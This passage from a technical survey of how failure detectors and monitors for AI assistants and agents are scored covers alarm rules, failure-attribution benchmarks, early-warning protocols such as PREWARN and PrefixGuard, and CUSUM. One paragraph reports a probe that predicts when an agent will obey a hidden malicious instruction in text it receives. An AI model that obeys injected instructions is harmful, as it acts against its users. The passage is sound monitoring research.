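| Volunteers, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 16% | 3.5% |

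If 1% of discussions derailed, even the volunteers would raise about 28 false alarms for every correct one. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the participants themselves may not yet know whether they will lose their tempers.

### Averaging the scores

The any-alarm rule is the same as comparing a conversation's highest score with the threshold. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) compare the average score with a threshold instead, because a single odd score at the second comment can otherwise flag a civil discussion, even if every later score is low. The average stays high only if the model gives high scores early and keeps giving them.

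They tested both rules on Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub discussions, and the results depend on the model. One model is RoBERTa, a standard language model. The other is their own, which also learns what each comment does, such as criticising or agreeing. The following figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over training sets of different sizes.

| | RoBERTa, highest score | RoBERTa, average score | Their model, highest score | Their model, average score |
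|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 63.6 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Reddit | 67.9 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| GitHub | 62.1 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 66.8 |

Using the average score instead of the highest lowered RoBERTa's result on two of the three collections but raised their own model's result on all three. The largest differences are on GitHub, but they deserve the least weight because the whole collection has only 202 derailed discussions and the test set about 40. The choice of rule also changes the ranking on Reddit, where RoBERTa is slightly ahead by highest score and their model is ahead by average score.

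Averaging works best against isolated false alarms, and many false alarms in this task aren't isolated. Gemma2's last forecast flagged 17.4% of civil Reddit discussions. Yuan and colleagues report that discussions in the Reddit training data average about six comments. If Gemma2 had flagged each of six comments independently at that rate, the any-alarm rule would have flagged 68% of civil discussions, but it flagged 34.2%. The model may raise fewer alarms early in a discussion, which would explain part of the gap, but most of it is more likely due to alarms clustering in the same discussions. About half of the discussions with a false alarm still had one at the end, and averaging would remove few of those.

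The average over a whole discussion is also unknown until the discussion ends. A live system would have to use a running average of the scores so far, which reacts slowly when a long, calm discussion suddenly turns hostile.

Averaging is a poor choice for an assistant's errors because a wrong tool call may occupy a single turn, whereas tension tends to last for several comments. If a detector gives the faulty reply at turn 2 of the bus booking a score of 1 and the other eight replies 0, the average is 0.11. An error-free booking that scores 0.12 at every turn would rank above it. In a 50-turn conversation with one turn scored 1 and the rest 0, the average would be 0.02.

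Requiring two alarms before flagging a conversation fails for the same reason. In the worked example, it would cut the share of clean nine-turn dialogues flagged from 14.5% to 1.0%. But each error dialogue has only one faulty reply, so the second alarm would have to be false, and recall would fall from 91% to 6%. When one bad turn makes a conversation bad, the any-alarm rule is hard to replace, and the practical way to reduce false flags is to lower the false positive rate per turn.

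## Judging the finished dialogue compared with judging each prefix

The any-alarm rule classifies a whole conversation by combining the results of checks that were each run on only a prefix. A detector can instead judge the finished dialogue in a single pass.

### What the later turns add

A finished dialogue contains the user's reactions, which are evidence about earlier replies. For example, someone who is offered the wrong bus may complain, correct a detail or rephrase the request. The finished dialogue also contains the outcome, such as a confirmed purchase or a user who gave up.

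Reading once is also cheaper. If every turn has the same length, checking all nine prefixes of the bus booking means reading 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 turns of text, against nine for a single reading. For a 50-turn conversation, the figures are 1,275 and 50. (A system that stores its work on earlier text avoids much of this repetition.)

The main drawback of judging only the finished dialogue is that the alarm comes after the assistant has acted, for example by buying a ticket. The input is also the full conversation, and its length makes it harder for a language model to find one bad step. A detector or human annotator that has seen how the conversation ended may also call a reply careless even though it looked reasonable at the time.

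### An error that shows only later

Suppose the user in the bus booking wants to leave from Vancouver in Washington State but writes only "Vancouver". At turn 3 the assistant searches for buses from the much larger Vancouver in British Columbia. At turn 5 it names the stations, and at turn 6 the user objects that this is the wrong city. A detector that sees the finished dialogue can trace the objection back to the search, but one that sees only the prefix ending at turn 3 has just an ambiguous place name to judge the search by.

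The correct label for that prefix depends on the purpose of the test. A hindsight label would be "error", because the search was wrong for this user. A label based only on the prefix would be "no error" if a careful reader of the prefix would have made the same assumption. A strict annotator might say the assistant should have asked which Vancouver the user meant, but that objection is easier to think of after reading turn 6.

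Recall can change considerably depending on whether errors are labeled from the finished dialogue or from each prefix. Suppose 72 of the 360 errors in the worked example become apparent only in later turns, and the detector flags them no more often than it flags correct replies. It then catches 259 of the other 288 errors and one of the 72. Its recall is 72% with labels from the finished dialogue, which count all 360 errors, and 90% with labels from the prefix, which count only the 288.

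The prefix label is fairer for judging a detector that must act at turn 3. The hindsight label is right for an operator who wants to know how many users got the wrong service. A researcher can serve both purposes by recording the turn where each error happened (3) and the turn where the evidence appeared (6). An alarm at turn 6 can then count as a late detection, whereas ToolCritic's convention would make it a false alarm if the assistant's reply at that turn was correct.

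### The value of one more user message

Meena, Lopes and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Detection of Miscommunication in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured how much the user's next message helps detect miscommunication. Their "early" detector uses a system question, the user's answer and the reply the system is about to give. The "late" detector also uses the user's reaction to that reply. A third detector, for offline analysis, adds information from human transcripts of the speech. The scores below are balanced accuracies for detectors made of learned rules.

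| System | Early | Late | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Go, bus information in Pittsburgh | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Swedish call centre | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Cambridge restaurant guide | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The user's reaction helped with the first two systems, which often ask questions such as "Did I get that right?" and receive a plain "no". The restaurant guide seldom asks, so its users correct it by repeating themselves, which is harder to recognise. The gain also depends on the detector, and with a different learning method the Let's Go score rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. Later turns therefore help when they contain a reaction the detector can recognise, but a user who doesn't notice the wrong date won't react to it.

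### Three ways to search a failed run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared judging a finished record with judging it piece by piece in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles, such as planning or browsing the web, work on one task. For each run, three experts marked the agent responsible and the "decisive" error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The work took them about 84 hours.

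A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then had to find the same agent and step in one of three ways:

- All at once: the judge reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log as it grows and decides at each step whether that step contains a mistake. It stops at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the judge starts with the complete log, decides which half contains the mistake, and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

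The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The short runs have at most 10 steps and come from automatically assembled systems. The long runs have 5 to 130 steps and come from a system designed by hand. The first figure in each pair is for when the judge had the correct answer to the task, and the second is for when it did not.

| Judging method | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
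|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Judging the whole conversation at once identified the agent at fault most often in all four comparisons. Step-by-step judging found the exact step most often in three of the four, but its lead on the long runs was tiny. The percentages for those runs are consistent with a set of 57 or 58, so 8.8% is five correct steps and 3.5% is two. On the short runs, all three methods found the step less often than random choice when they weren't given the correct answer.

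Step-by-step judging also used the most tokens (word pieces) of the three methods, averaging 87,720 on the long runs, compared with 34,659 for binary search and 17,106 for a single reading. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining methods. The judge read the full log once to pick an agent, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step judging alone, but used 149,177 tokens.

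### Why a full reading misses the exact step

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking to context. Naming the agent requires seeing everyone's behaviour, which only the full log shows, while finding one step in a long log is a kind of retrieval that language models do badly.

The second half of this explanation is doubtful. A single reading also did worse than random choice on runs of at most 10 steps, where the judge had few steps to search. On the long runs, it often came close to the right step. If an answer within five steps counts as correct, a single reading scores 43.1% and step-by-step judging scores 33.6%. With a single reading, the judge finds the right part of the log more often but then names the wrong step within it.

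Step-by-step judging has a different weakness: any false alarm before the decisive error ends the search. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the decisive error is at step 25, it reaches that step only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). This may be why its step accuracy fell especially sharply as logs grew longer. The judge also looks for any mistake, while the labels mark the earliest step that decided the outcome, so if it correctly flags a harmless slip at step 2, its answer is scored as wrong.

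### The ranking with newer models

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, repeated the comparison with three recent models on all 184 runs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible agent** | | | |
| All at once | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 45.7 | 41.3 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
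| **Exact step** | | | |
| All at once | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 34.8 | 37.5 |

The original ranking holds only in part. A single reading is still the best method for identifying the agent with two of the three models, and still the worst for finding the exact step. But binary search is now the best method for finding the step with every model. It starts with the complete log, so seeing the whole run is not what prevents a judge from locating the error.

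The near misses also support this. When the judge read the run once and named the wrong step, it was off by one step in 35% to 37% of cases, compared with 18% to 25% for the other two methods. The judge may be miscounting steps or blaming a step next to the faulty one, and the published scores don't show which. Some near misses are luck, since most of the runs are short.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, also uses the finished run. It splits a long log into segments, reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others, and traces how later steps used earlier results. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step of the error in 52.7% of runs. Without the segments, accuracy fell to 44.6%, so input length does matter. Removing only the links that trace how an error spread lowered accuracy more, to 40.2%. On runs of 33 steps or more, even the full method found only 17.2% of the errors.

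The three original methods perform almost equally well on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Who&When Pro inserts errors deliberately, much as Hamad and colleagues did for ToolCritic. On 300 text runs, the methods found the exact step 64% to 72% of the time, and for any one model they differed by at most 5.4 percentage points.

The ranking can reverse with small models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the short runs, six of the seven found the exact step of the error more often when they read the whole run once than when they judged it step by step. No prompting method was consistently best.

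### How far experts agree on the faulty step

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the low scores on Who&When come from its labels. They had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs, and the experts disagreed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. A judge that picks a defensible step can then be marked wrong only because the benchmark allows one answer.

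This is a good reason to distrust small differences in step accuracy, but the labels can't explain all of the low scores. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, which found the marked step in 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones. With the three basic methods, GPT-4o never exceeded 26% on short runs or 9% on long ones. They scored the newer model on a subset of the runs, and it may have seen the public benchmark in training, but better judgement probably explains much of the gap.

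### A test without successful runs

Every run in Who&When failed, so it can't be used to measure how often any of these methods would raise a false alarm on a successful run. The judges are told that there is an error to find. Binary search can't return "no error", because it always ends on one step.

Suppose an operator applied binary search to 1,000 runs, 100 of which had failed. Binary search always names a step, even in a successful run. With the 34.8% accuracy measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would name the decisive step in about 35 runs and raise a false alarm in the other 965, including all 900 successful ones, for a precision of 3.5%. The operator would first need another way to identify the failed runs, such as checking final answers. Step-by-step judging can finish without raising an alarm, but Who&When doesn't measure how often it would do so on a successful run.

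### One detector at four points in a dialogue

In *TRACER*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested the same detector on partial and finished dialogues, including successful ones. The detector, also called TRACER, forecasts whether a conversation about a task, such as booking a hotel or a train, will fail. It uses a running record of what the user wants, for example "hotel area: north", together with signs of trouble such as details that keep changing. The next table shows its scores when it is given only the first part of each dialogue.

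| Share of the dialogue visible | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.666 | 0.209 |
| 50% | 0.722 | 0.317 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.461 |
| 100% | 0.819 | 0.524 |

Each row contains one item per dialogue, so the base rate is the same in every row and the scores are comparable. The last quarter of the dialogue adds almost nothing to AUROC. Endings may still contain useful evidence, because TRACER's input is the record of the user's wishes, not the conversation itself, and a final "that's not what I asked for" may not appear in that record.

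The detector also depends on an accurate record. Its AUROC over all prefixes was 0.741 with the dataset's own annotations but 0.617 with an automatically generated record. In a live system, it would also be unclear when a quarter of the conversation had passed.

TRACER forecasts whether a dialogue will fail, so every prefix is labeled with the final outcome. The first turn of a failed dialogue is therefore positive even if the assistant has done nothing wrong. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that many false positives were dialogues that went through real confusion and then recovered, like the heated discussions that calm down.

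The scores also don't carry over reliably to other data. Without retraining, TRACER had an AUROC of 0.771 on ABCD, a collection of customer-service conversations. On Schema-Guided Dialogue, the source of the bus booking, it scored 0.494, no better than chance.

### Turns, conversations and remaining steps

The unit of counting also affects the assistant's own score. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ABCD, gives the example of an assistant that gets one turn wrong in a four-turn conversation. It scores 75% by turn and 0% by conversation.

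They propose a "cascading" score between these extremes. For each turn, it measures what share of the turns from that one to the end the assistant gets right before its first mistake. If the assistant gets only turn C wrong, it scores two of four starting from A, one of three from B, none of two from C, and one of one from D, for an average of 45.8%.

This scores an assistant, not a detector, and it uses suffixes, the parts of a conversation from some turn to the end, where roll-out scoring uses prefixes. The same rule gives very different results for a single mistake in other positions:

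| Turn with the mistake | By turn | By conversation | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0% | 75.0% |
| B | 75% | 0% | 56.3% |
| C | 75% | 0% | 45.8% |
| D | 75% | 0% | 47.9% |

A mistake at the start affects the score least, because each suffix begins with a correct history and only one of the four includes turn A. In a live conversation, however, an early mistake may do the most damage.

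### Which question each evaluation answers

| Question | What the detector reads | Label it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant send this reply? | The prefix, including the draft | Whether the newest reply is wrong, judged from the prefix | ToolCritic |
| Is this conversation heading for failure? | The prefix | The final outcome | TRACER |
| Did this conversation go wrong? | The finished dialogue | Whether it contains an error or failed | TRACER with 100% visible |
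| Where did this failed run go wrong? | The finished run, or its steps in order | The decisive step | Who&When |

An operator who wants to stop a faulty purchase needs a detector tested on the first question. A good score on finished text can't show that an alarm would have come in time, as De Negri and colleagues point out for monitors of single responses. For someone repairing the assistant after a week of complaints, the last question matters more, and it's fine if the detector needs the whole conversation.

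## Scoring how early or late the alarm comes

An operator can stop a faulty purchase only if the alarm comes before the assistant spends the money. Neither turn-level precision nor a single verdict per conversation measures this. In one version of the bus booking, the assistant searches for 15 March at turn 2 and buys the ticket at turn 8. If every reply that relies on the wrong date counts as an error, six turns are positive. Suppose one detector raises its only alarm at turn 2, and another raises its only alarm at turn 8, after the purchase. Each detector has 100% turn-level precision, finds one of the six errors, and correctly flags the conversation.

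ToolCritic's test can't record a late alarm, because each faulty dialogue ends at the error. A detector that would flag the error one turn later gets the same score as one that would never flag it.

### Onset, lead and delay

Timing is easiest to define for a failure that lasts, such as the repetition loops that De Negri and colleagues study. The onset is the first token of the loop. The first alarm is the first token at which the monitor's score reaches its threshold. If the alarm comes before the onset, the distance between them is the lead, and if it comes afterwards, the distance is the delay. Here is an imaginary response with two monitors running on it:

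| Token | 744 | 830 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Warning window opens | Monitor A's first alarm | Onset of the loop | Monitor B's first alarm | Length limit |
| **Distance from onset** | −256 | −170 | 0 | +150 | +3,096 |

Monitor A has a lead of 170 tokens, so an operator could restart the response before any of the loop appears. Monitor B has a delay of 150 tokens. Its alarm comes too late to prevent the loop, but stopping the response then would still avoid nearly 3,000 tokens of repetition.

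A lead means little without a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses on which the monitor may raise an alarm. Without this limit, a useless monitor could achieve the longest possible lead by firing at the first token of every response.

### How PREWARN works

De Negri and colleagues propose the PREWARN protocol for scoring monitors against this timeline. The protocol requires a score for every token, a set of responses with known onsets, and a budget.

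1. Set the threshold on validation data. Find the highest score in each healthy response, then choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of healthy responses with an alarm within the budget. With 1,000 healthy responses and a budget of 5%, at most 50 of the highest scores may reach the threshold.
2. Run the monitor on the test responses with that threshold, and record every token it flags.
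3. Compare the flagged tokens with the onset.

The third step produces several measures. The detection rate is the share of failing responses with an alarm anywhere. Among those responses, the early-warning rate is the share whose first alarm comes before the onset. Warning coverage is the share of tokens in the warning window, the last 256 tokens before the onset, that the monitor flags.

A poor monitor can score well on some of these measures. The early-warning rate leaves out failing responses with no alarm, so a monitor that finds only three loops in a hundred could still score 100%. Warning coverage rises if a monitor flags more tokens everywhere. De Negri and colleagues therefore also report how much of the earlier text the monitor flags, and compare the early-warning rate with that of random alarms under the same budget. On one model, random alarms found only 29% of the loops, but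 34% of those alarms came before the onset.

For harmful content, where a miss may be worse than a false alarm, an operator could use the budget to limit the share of failures that the monitor misses instead of limiting false alarms.

### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts and stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its marks on the test responses.

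Their monitors are probes, small linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it writes. Frozen probes use the activations unchanged, while adapted probes are trained together with small additions to the layers below them, which makes the signal easier to read but requires a second pass through those layers. They compared the probes with six untrained rules, including one based only on length that raises an alarm at the last token of any response that reaches the limit.

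| Budget of 5% | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test responses with a loop | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| **AUROC for whole responses** | | | |
| Length-only rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| Frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Adapted probe | 0.9982 | 0.9948 | 0.9952 |
| **Early-warning rate** | | | |
| Length-only rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
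| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| **Frozen probe's median first alarm** | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |

The length-only rule has an almost perfect AUROC because every loop runs to the length limit and few healthy responses do. But its median alarm comes about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop starts, which is too late to serve as a warning.

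AUROC also hides large differences between probes. On Apertus, it stays above 0.96 whichever layer the probe reads, but the best layer has seven times the warning coverage of the worst. This happens because AUROC for whole responses uses only the highest token score in each response, and that token usually lies deep inside the loop. When De Negri and colleagues kept only that score, nearly all the early warnings disappeared but AUROC stayed the same. They also found that ranking 27 probes by AUROC on validation data only weakly predicted their ranking by warning coverage on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 means the same order). Ranking them by warning coverage on validation data gave 0.94.

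The probes on Apertus and Llama seem to warn of loops, but some of that success may come from response length. On these models, a loop usually starts after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could raise an alarm partly because the response has gone on too long. Consistent with this, the probes flag healthy responses more often as they get longer.

The comparison with the untrained rules also depends on where the onset is. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first cycle, but a rule that looks for repeated text can't recognise the loop until the second cycle begins. With a later onset, all the monitors' alarms would look earlier.

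A probe can stay within the false-alarm limit on new material and still give fewer early warnings. On two sources of prompts that were not in the training data, every probe raised false alarms on less than 1% of healthy responses. But the early-warning rate of the frozen probes fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral.

A 5% false-alarm limit is also high for a rare failure. Only 3.2% of the Apertus test responses contained a loop, so the frozen probe's precision on that test set was about 37%.

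### Why a budget per run is stricter than one per step

PREWARN's false-alarm budget applies to whole responses. The same percentage per token would be far looser, because false alarms add up over a response, as they do under the any-alarm rule. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of twenty independent checks gives a 64.2% chance of at least one during the run.

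*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) evaluates monitors that look for the start of a false passage in an answer, and allows them at most one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average. The answers average about 120 tokens, so if the alarms were independent, roughly 70% of fully correct answers would contain a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

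PREWARN doesn't assume that false alarms are independent, because it sets the threshold from the highest score in each healthy response. If false alarms cluster in a few responses, the highest scores already reflect this.

A high AUROC for single attempts doesn't show that a monitor can work within a false-alarm budget set per run. Gao tested a monitor that reads an agent's activations just after the agent receives text with a hidden malicious instruction, and predicts whether the agent will obey it. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget. The monitor's AUROC for single attempts was 0.92. With the threshold set for a 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. With the threshold set for 10%, it raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with safe attempts. Before the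 test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases, and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported, but it is still a reason not to choose a monitor by AUROC alone.

### PrefixGuard's warnings in agent runs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, apply a budget per run to AI agents. Their monitor, PrefixGuard, updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step, where a step is an action by the agent and the response to it:

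1. A fixed parser extracts the action, the tool, the tool's arguments and the result.
2. A small network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 types of event, with a probability for each type.
3. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier events, updates the risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk first reaches the threshold.

Training requires only the final outcome of each run and a chosen horizon, which is how many steps ahead the monitor should predict failure. With a horizon of three steps, the last four prefixes of a failed run are positive and all earlier ones are negative. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive.

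They used successful runs to set the threshold, aiming for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they had 718 such runs. They sorted these by each run's highest risk, from lowest to highest, and put the threshold just above the 648th value, which left 70 runs with an alarm.

The next table gives the results on the test runs. Recall is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counting as zero. PREWARN defines lead differently.

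| | Recall | Lead | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon of three steps** | | | |
| WebArena (websites) | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| **Unlimited horizon** | | | |
| WebArena | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
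| SkillsBench | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

Averaged over all horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The average lead was 15% to 39% of the run, compared with 3% to 12% for four older methods. One of these methods, which looks for unusual combinations of tool calls, had 100% recall on three of the benchmarks, but its lead there was only 4% to 8% of the run. On τ²-Bench, where runs average 15.5 steps, that is little more than one step of warning.

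The actual false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench exceeded the 10% budget at every horizon, ranging from 10.8% to 13.1%. The method keeps to the budget only on average over many random draws of runs, and only if later runs resemble those used to set the threshold. All the horizons use the same split of the data, so a single unlucky split may explain why the rate was too high at every horizon. An operator with a firm limit should still set the threshold to target a rate below it.

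As De Negri and colleagues point out, PrefixGuard's labels record only the final outcome, so PrefixGuard measures lead from the end of the run instead of from the start of the error. Its long leads therefore don't show that it warns before the agent goes wrong. If the decisive mistake is at step 3 of a 20-step run, an alarm at step 10 has a lead of 50% but comes seven steps after the mistake. The alarm could still save ten useless steps.

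Some early alarms may also reflect the task's difficulty more than the agent's actions. Every test task also appears in the training data, and about 78% of the WebArena runs failed. A monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail and raise its alarm almost at once. PrefixGuard has not been tested on new tasks or agents.

Failures are also common in all four benchmarks. If only one run in a hundred failed, PrefixGuard's average results on τ²-Bench would give a precision of about 7%.

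### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that compares each score with a threshold ignores whether the previous scores were also a little high. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics with uses in quality control, combines them. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here xₜ is the score at step t, and k is an allowance that lies between the typical normal score and the typical faulty one. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose k is 0.4, h is 0.8 and a failure begins at step 5:

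| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x − 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 1.2 |

The isolated high score at step 2 doesn't trigger an alarm, but the run of moderately high scores does at step 7, a delay of two steps. No threshold on single scores could do this, because a threshold of 0.7 or below would raise a false alarm at step 2 and a higher one would miss the failure. The sum never falls below zero, so a long normal stretch can't make it negative and delay a later alarm. Without that limit, the alarm in this example would come at step 8.

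Raising h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. CUSUM also needs the failure to last. If a wrong tool call affects only one reply, even a score of 1 adds only 0.6 to the sum, which is too little to trigger an alarm.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses CUSUM to monitor agents without any examples of failure. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and the size of its prediction error is the score. It keeps separate sums for the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action such as the time taken. It raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold, which Dubey sets, as in PREWARN, from the highest values in healthy validation runs.

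In the example traces that Dubey prints, the monitor raises its alarm one step after each inserted failure begins. Over many runs, detection depends on how long the run continues after that point. On a collection of 1,882 agent runs from another project, the monitor detected 51% of failures that had at least nine steps after the onset, compared with 17% for a simpler method without memory. Neither method detected any failures with three or fewer steps remaining. These made up 61% of the failures, so the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures overall at a 5% budget, despite an AUROC of 0.745.

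The threshold also transfers badly between models. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to runs by Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.89.

For some errors, a direct check works better than a statistical monitor. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates the totals in an agent's answer from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs.

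### How fast a monitor can notice a false passage

Itkin tests similar methods on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages word by word. The onset is the first marked token, and 943 of the answers have one. The theory of change detection sets a lower limit on the average delay:

delay ≥ ln γ / D, approximately,

where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each faulty token supplies. With γ = 100 and an estimated D of 3.5, the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The limit is only a rough guide, because the formula is exact only for very large γ. The estimate of D also assumes bell-shaped distributions, which Itkin finds to be a poor description of the data.

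Real monitors are much slower. A linear model that scores each token separately takes 31 tokens to raise the alarm. A more flexible model that also has no memory takes 18, and a recurrent network that learns to accumulate evidence as CUSUM does takes 11 to 13 among the onsets it catches. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better scores for single tokens, and only about a quarter comes from adding them up.

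The delay of 11 to 13 tokens makes the network look more useful than it is, because it covers only the onsets the network catches, which are fewer than a third of the total. A measure that also accounts for the missed onsets gives a delay of 56 to 66 tokens. The average marked passage is about 11 tokens long, so even a successful alarm often comes after the false claim is complete.

### Sepsis alarms that follow the doctor

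Hospitals have a similar problem with programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program can score well by raising its alarm after doctors have begun treatment.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, on records of 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The researchers scored the same predictions three times, with an earlier cut-off each time, and used each patient's highest risk before the cut-off. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids and certain blood tests.

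| Predictions that count | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The precision in the last row is about what an operator would get from choosing patients at random. Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so even the middle row includes many predictions that gave doctors no new information. The program also uses clinicians' orders as data, so it can partly detect the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

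Part of the fall probably comes from using each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more predictions. In the first row, patients with sepsis had more predictions because they stayed for a median of 268 hours. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in intensive-care data from Berlin. In that study, matching the cut-off times of patients with and without sepsis improved the results based on each patient's highest score.

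Later results for the same product are mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a median lead of 0 minutes for the first version at two emergency departments in 2023. The second version did much better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Judged against the first signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at four sites. The median lead among the patients it correctly flagged was 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

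In a conversation with an assistant, the user's complaint is comparable to the doctor's order. In the booking with the wrong Vancouver, a detector might raise its alarm at turn 6 only because the user has just objected to the city. To test for this, a researcher can truncate each faulty conversation just before the first complaint, truncate the error-free ones at similar lengths, and score the detector again.

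## Whether the test stream resembles real use

Hamad and colleagues rolled out their test dialogues to "simulate real-world scenarios where errors are sparse". This does make errors sparse, but the base rate, about 7% of turns in the worked example, reflects the test's design rather than how often assistants make mistakes.

### Base rates in tests and in use

Published test sets have base rates from 0.2% to 100%, partly because they define errors differently. Mayr and colleagues tested ChatChecker on data from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, in which several people label each reply as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, count a reply as positive if at least half of the annotators labeled it a breakdown or a possible breakdown. One of their examples is an assistant that says it is nice to shop alone and, two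 replies later, that it is fun to shop with somebody. Counting only definite breakdowns would lower the base rate for the same set of replies.

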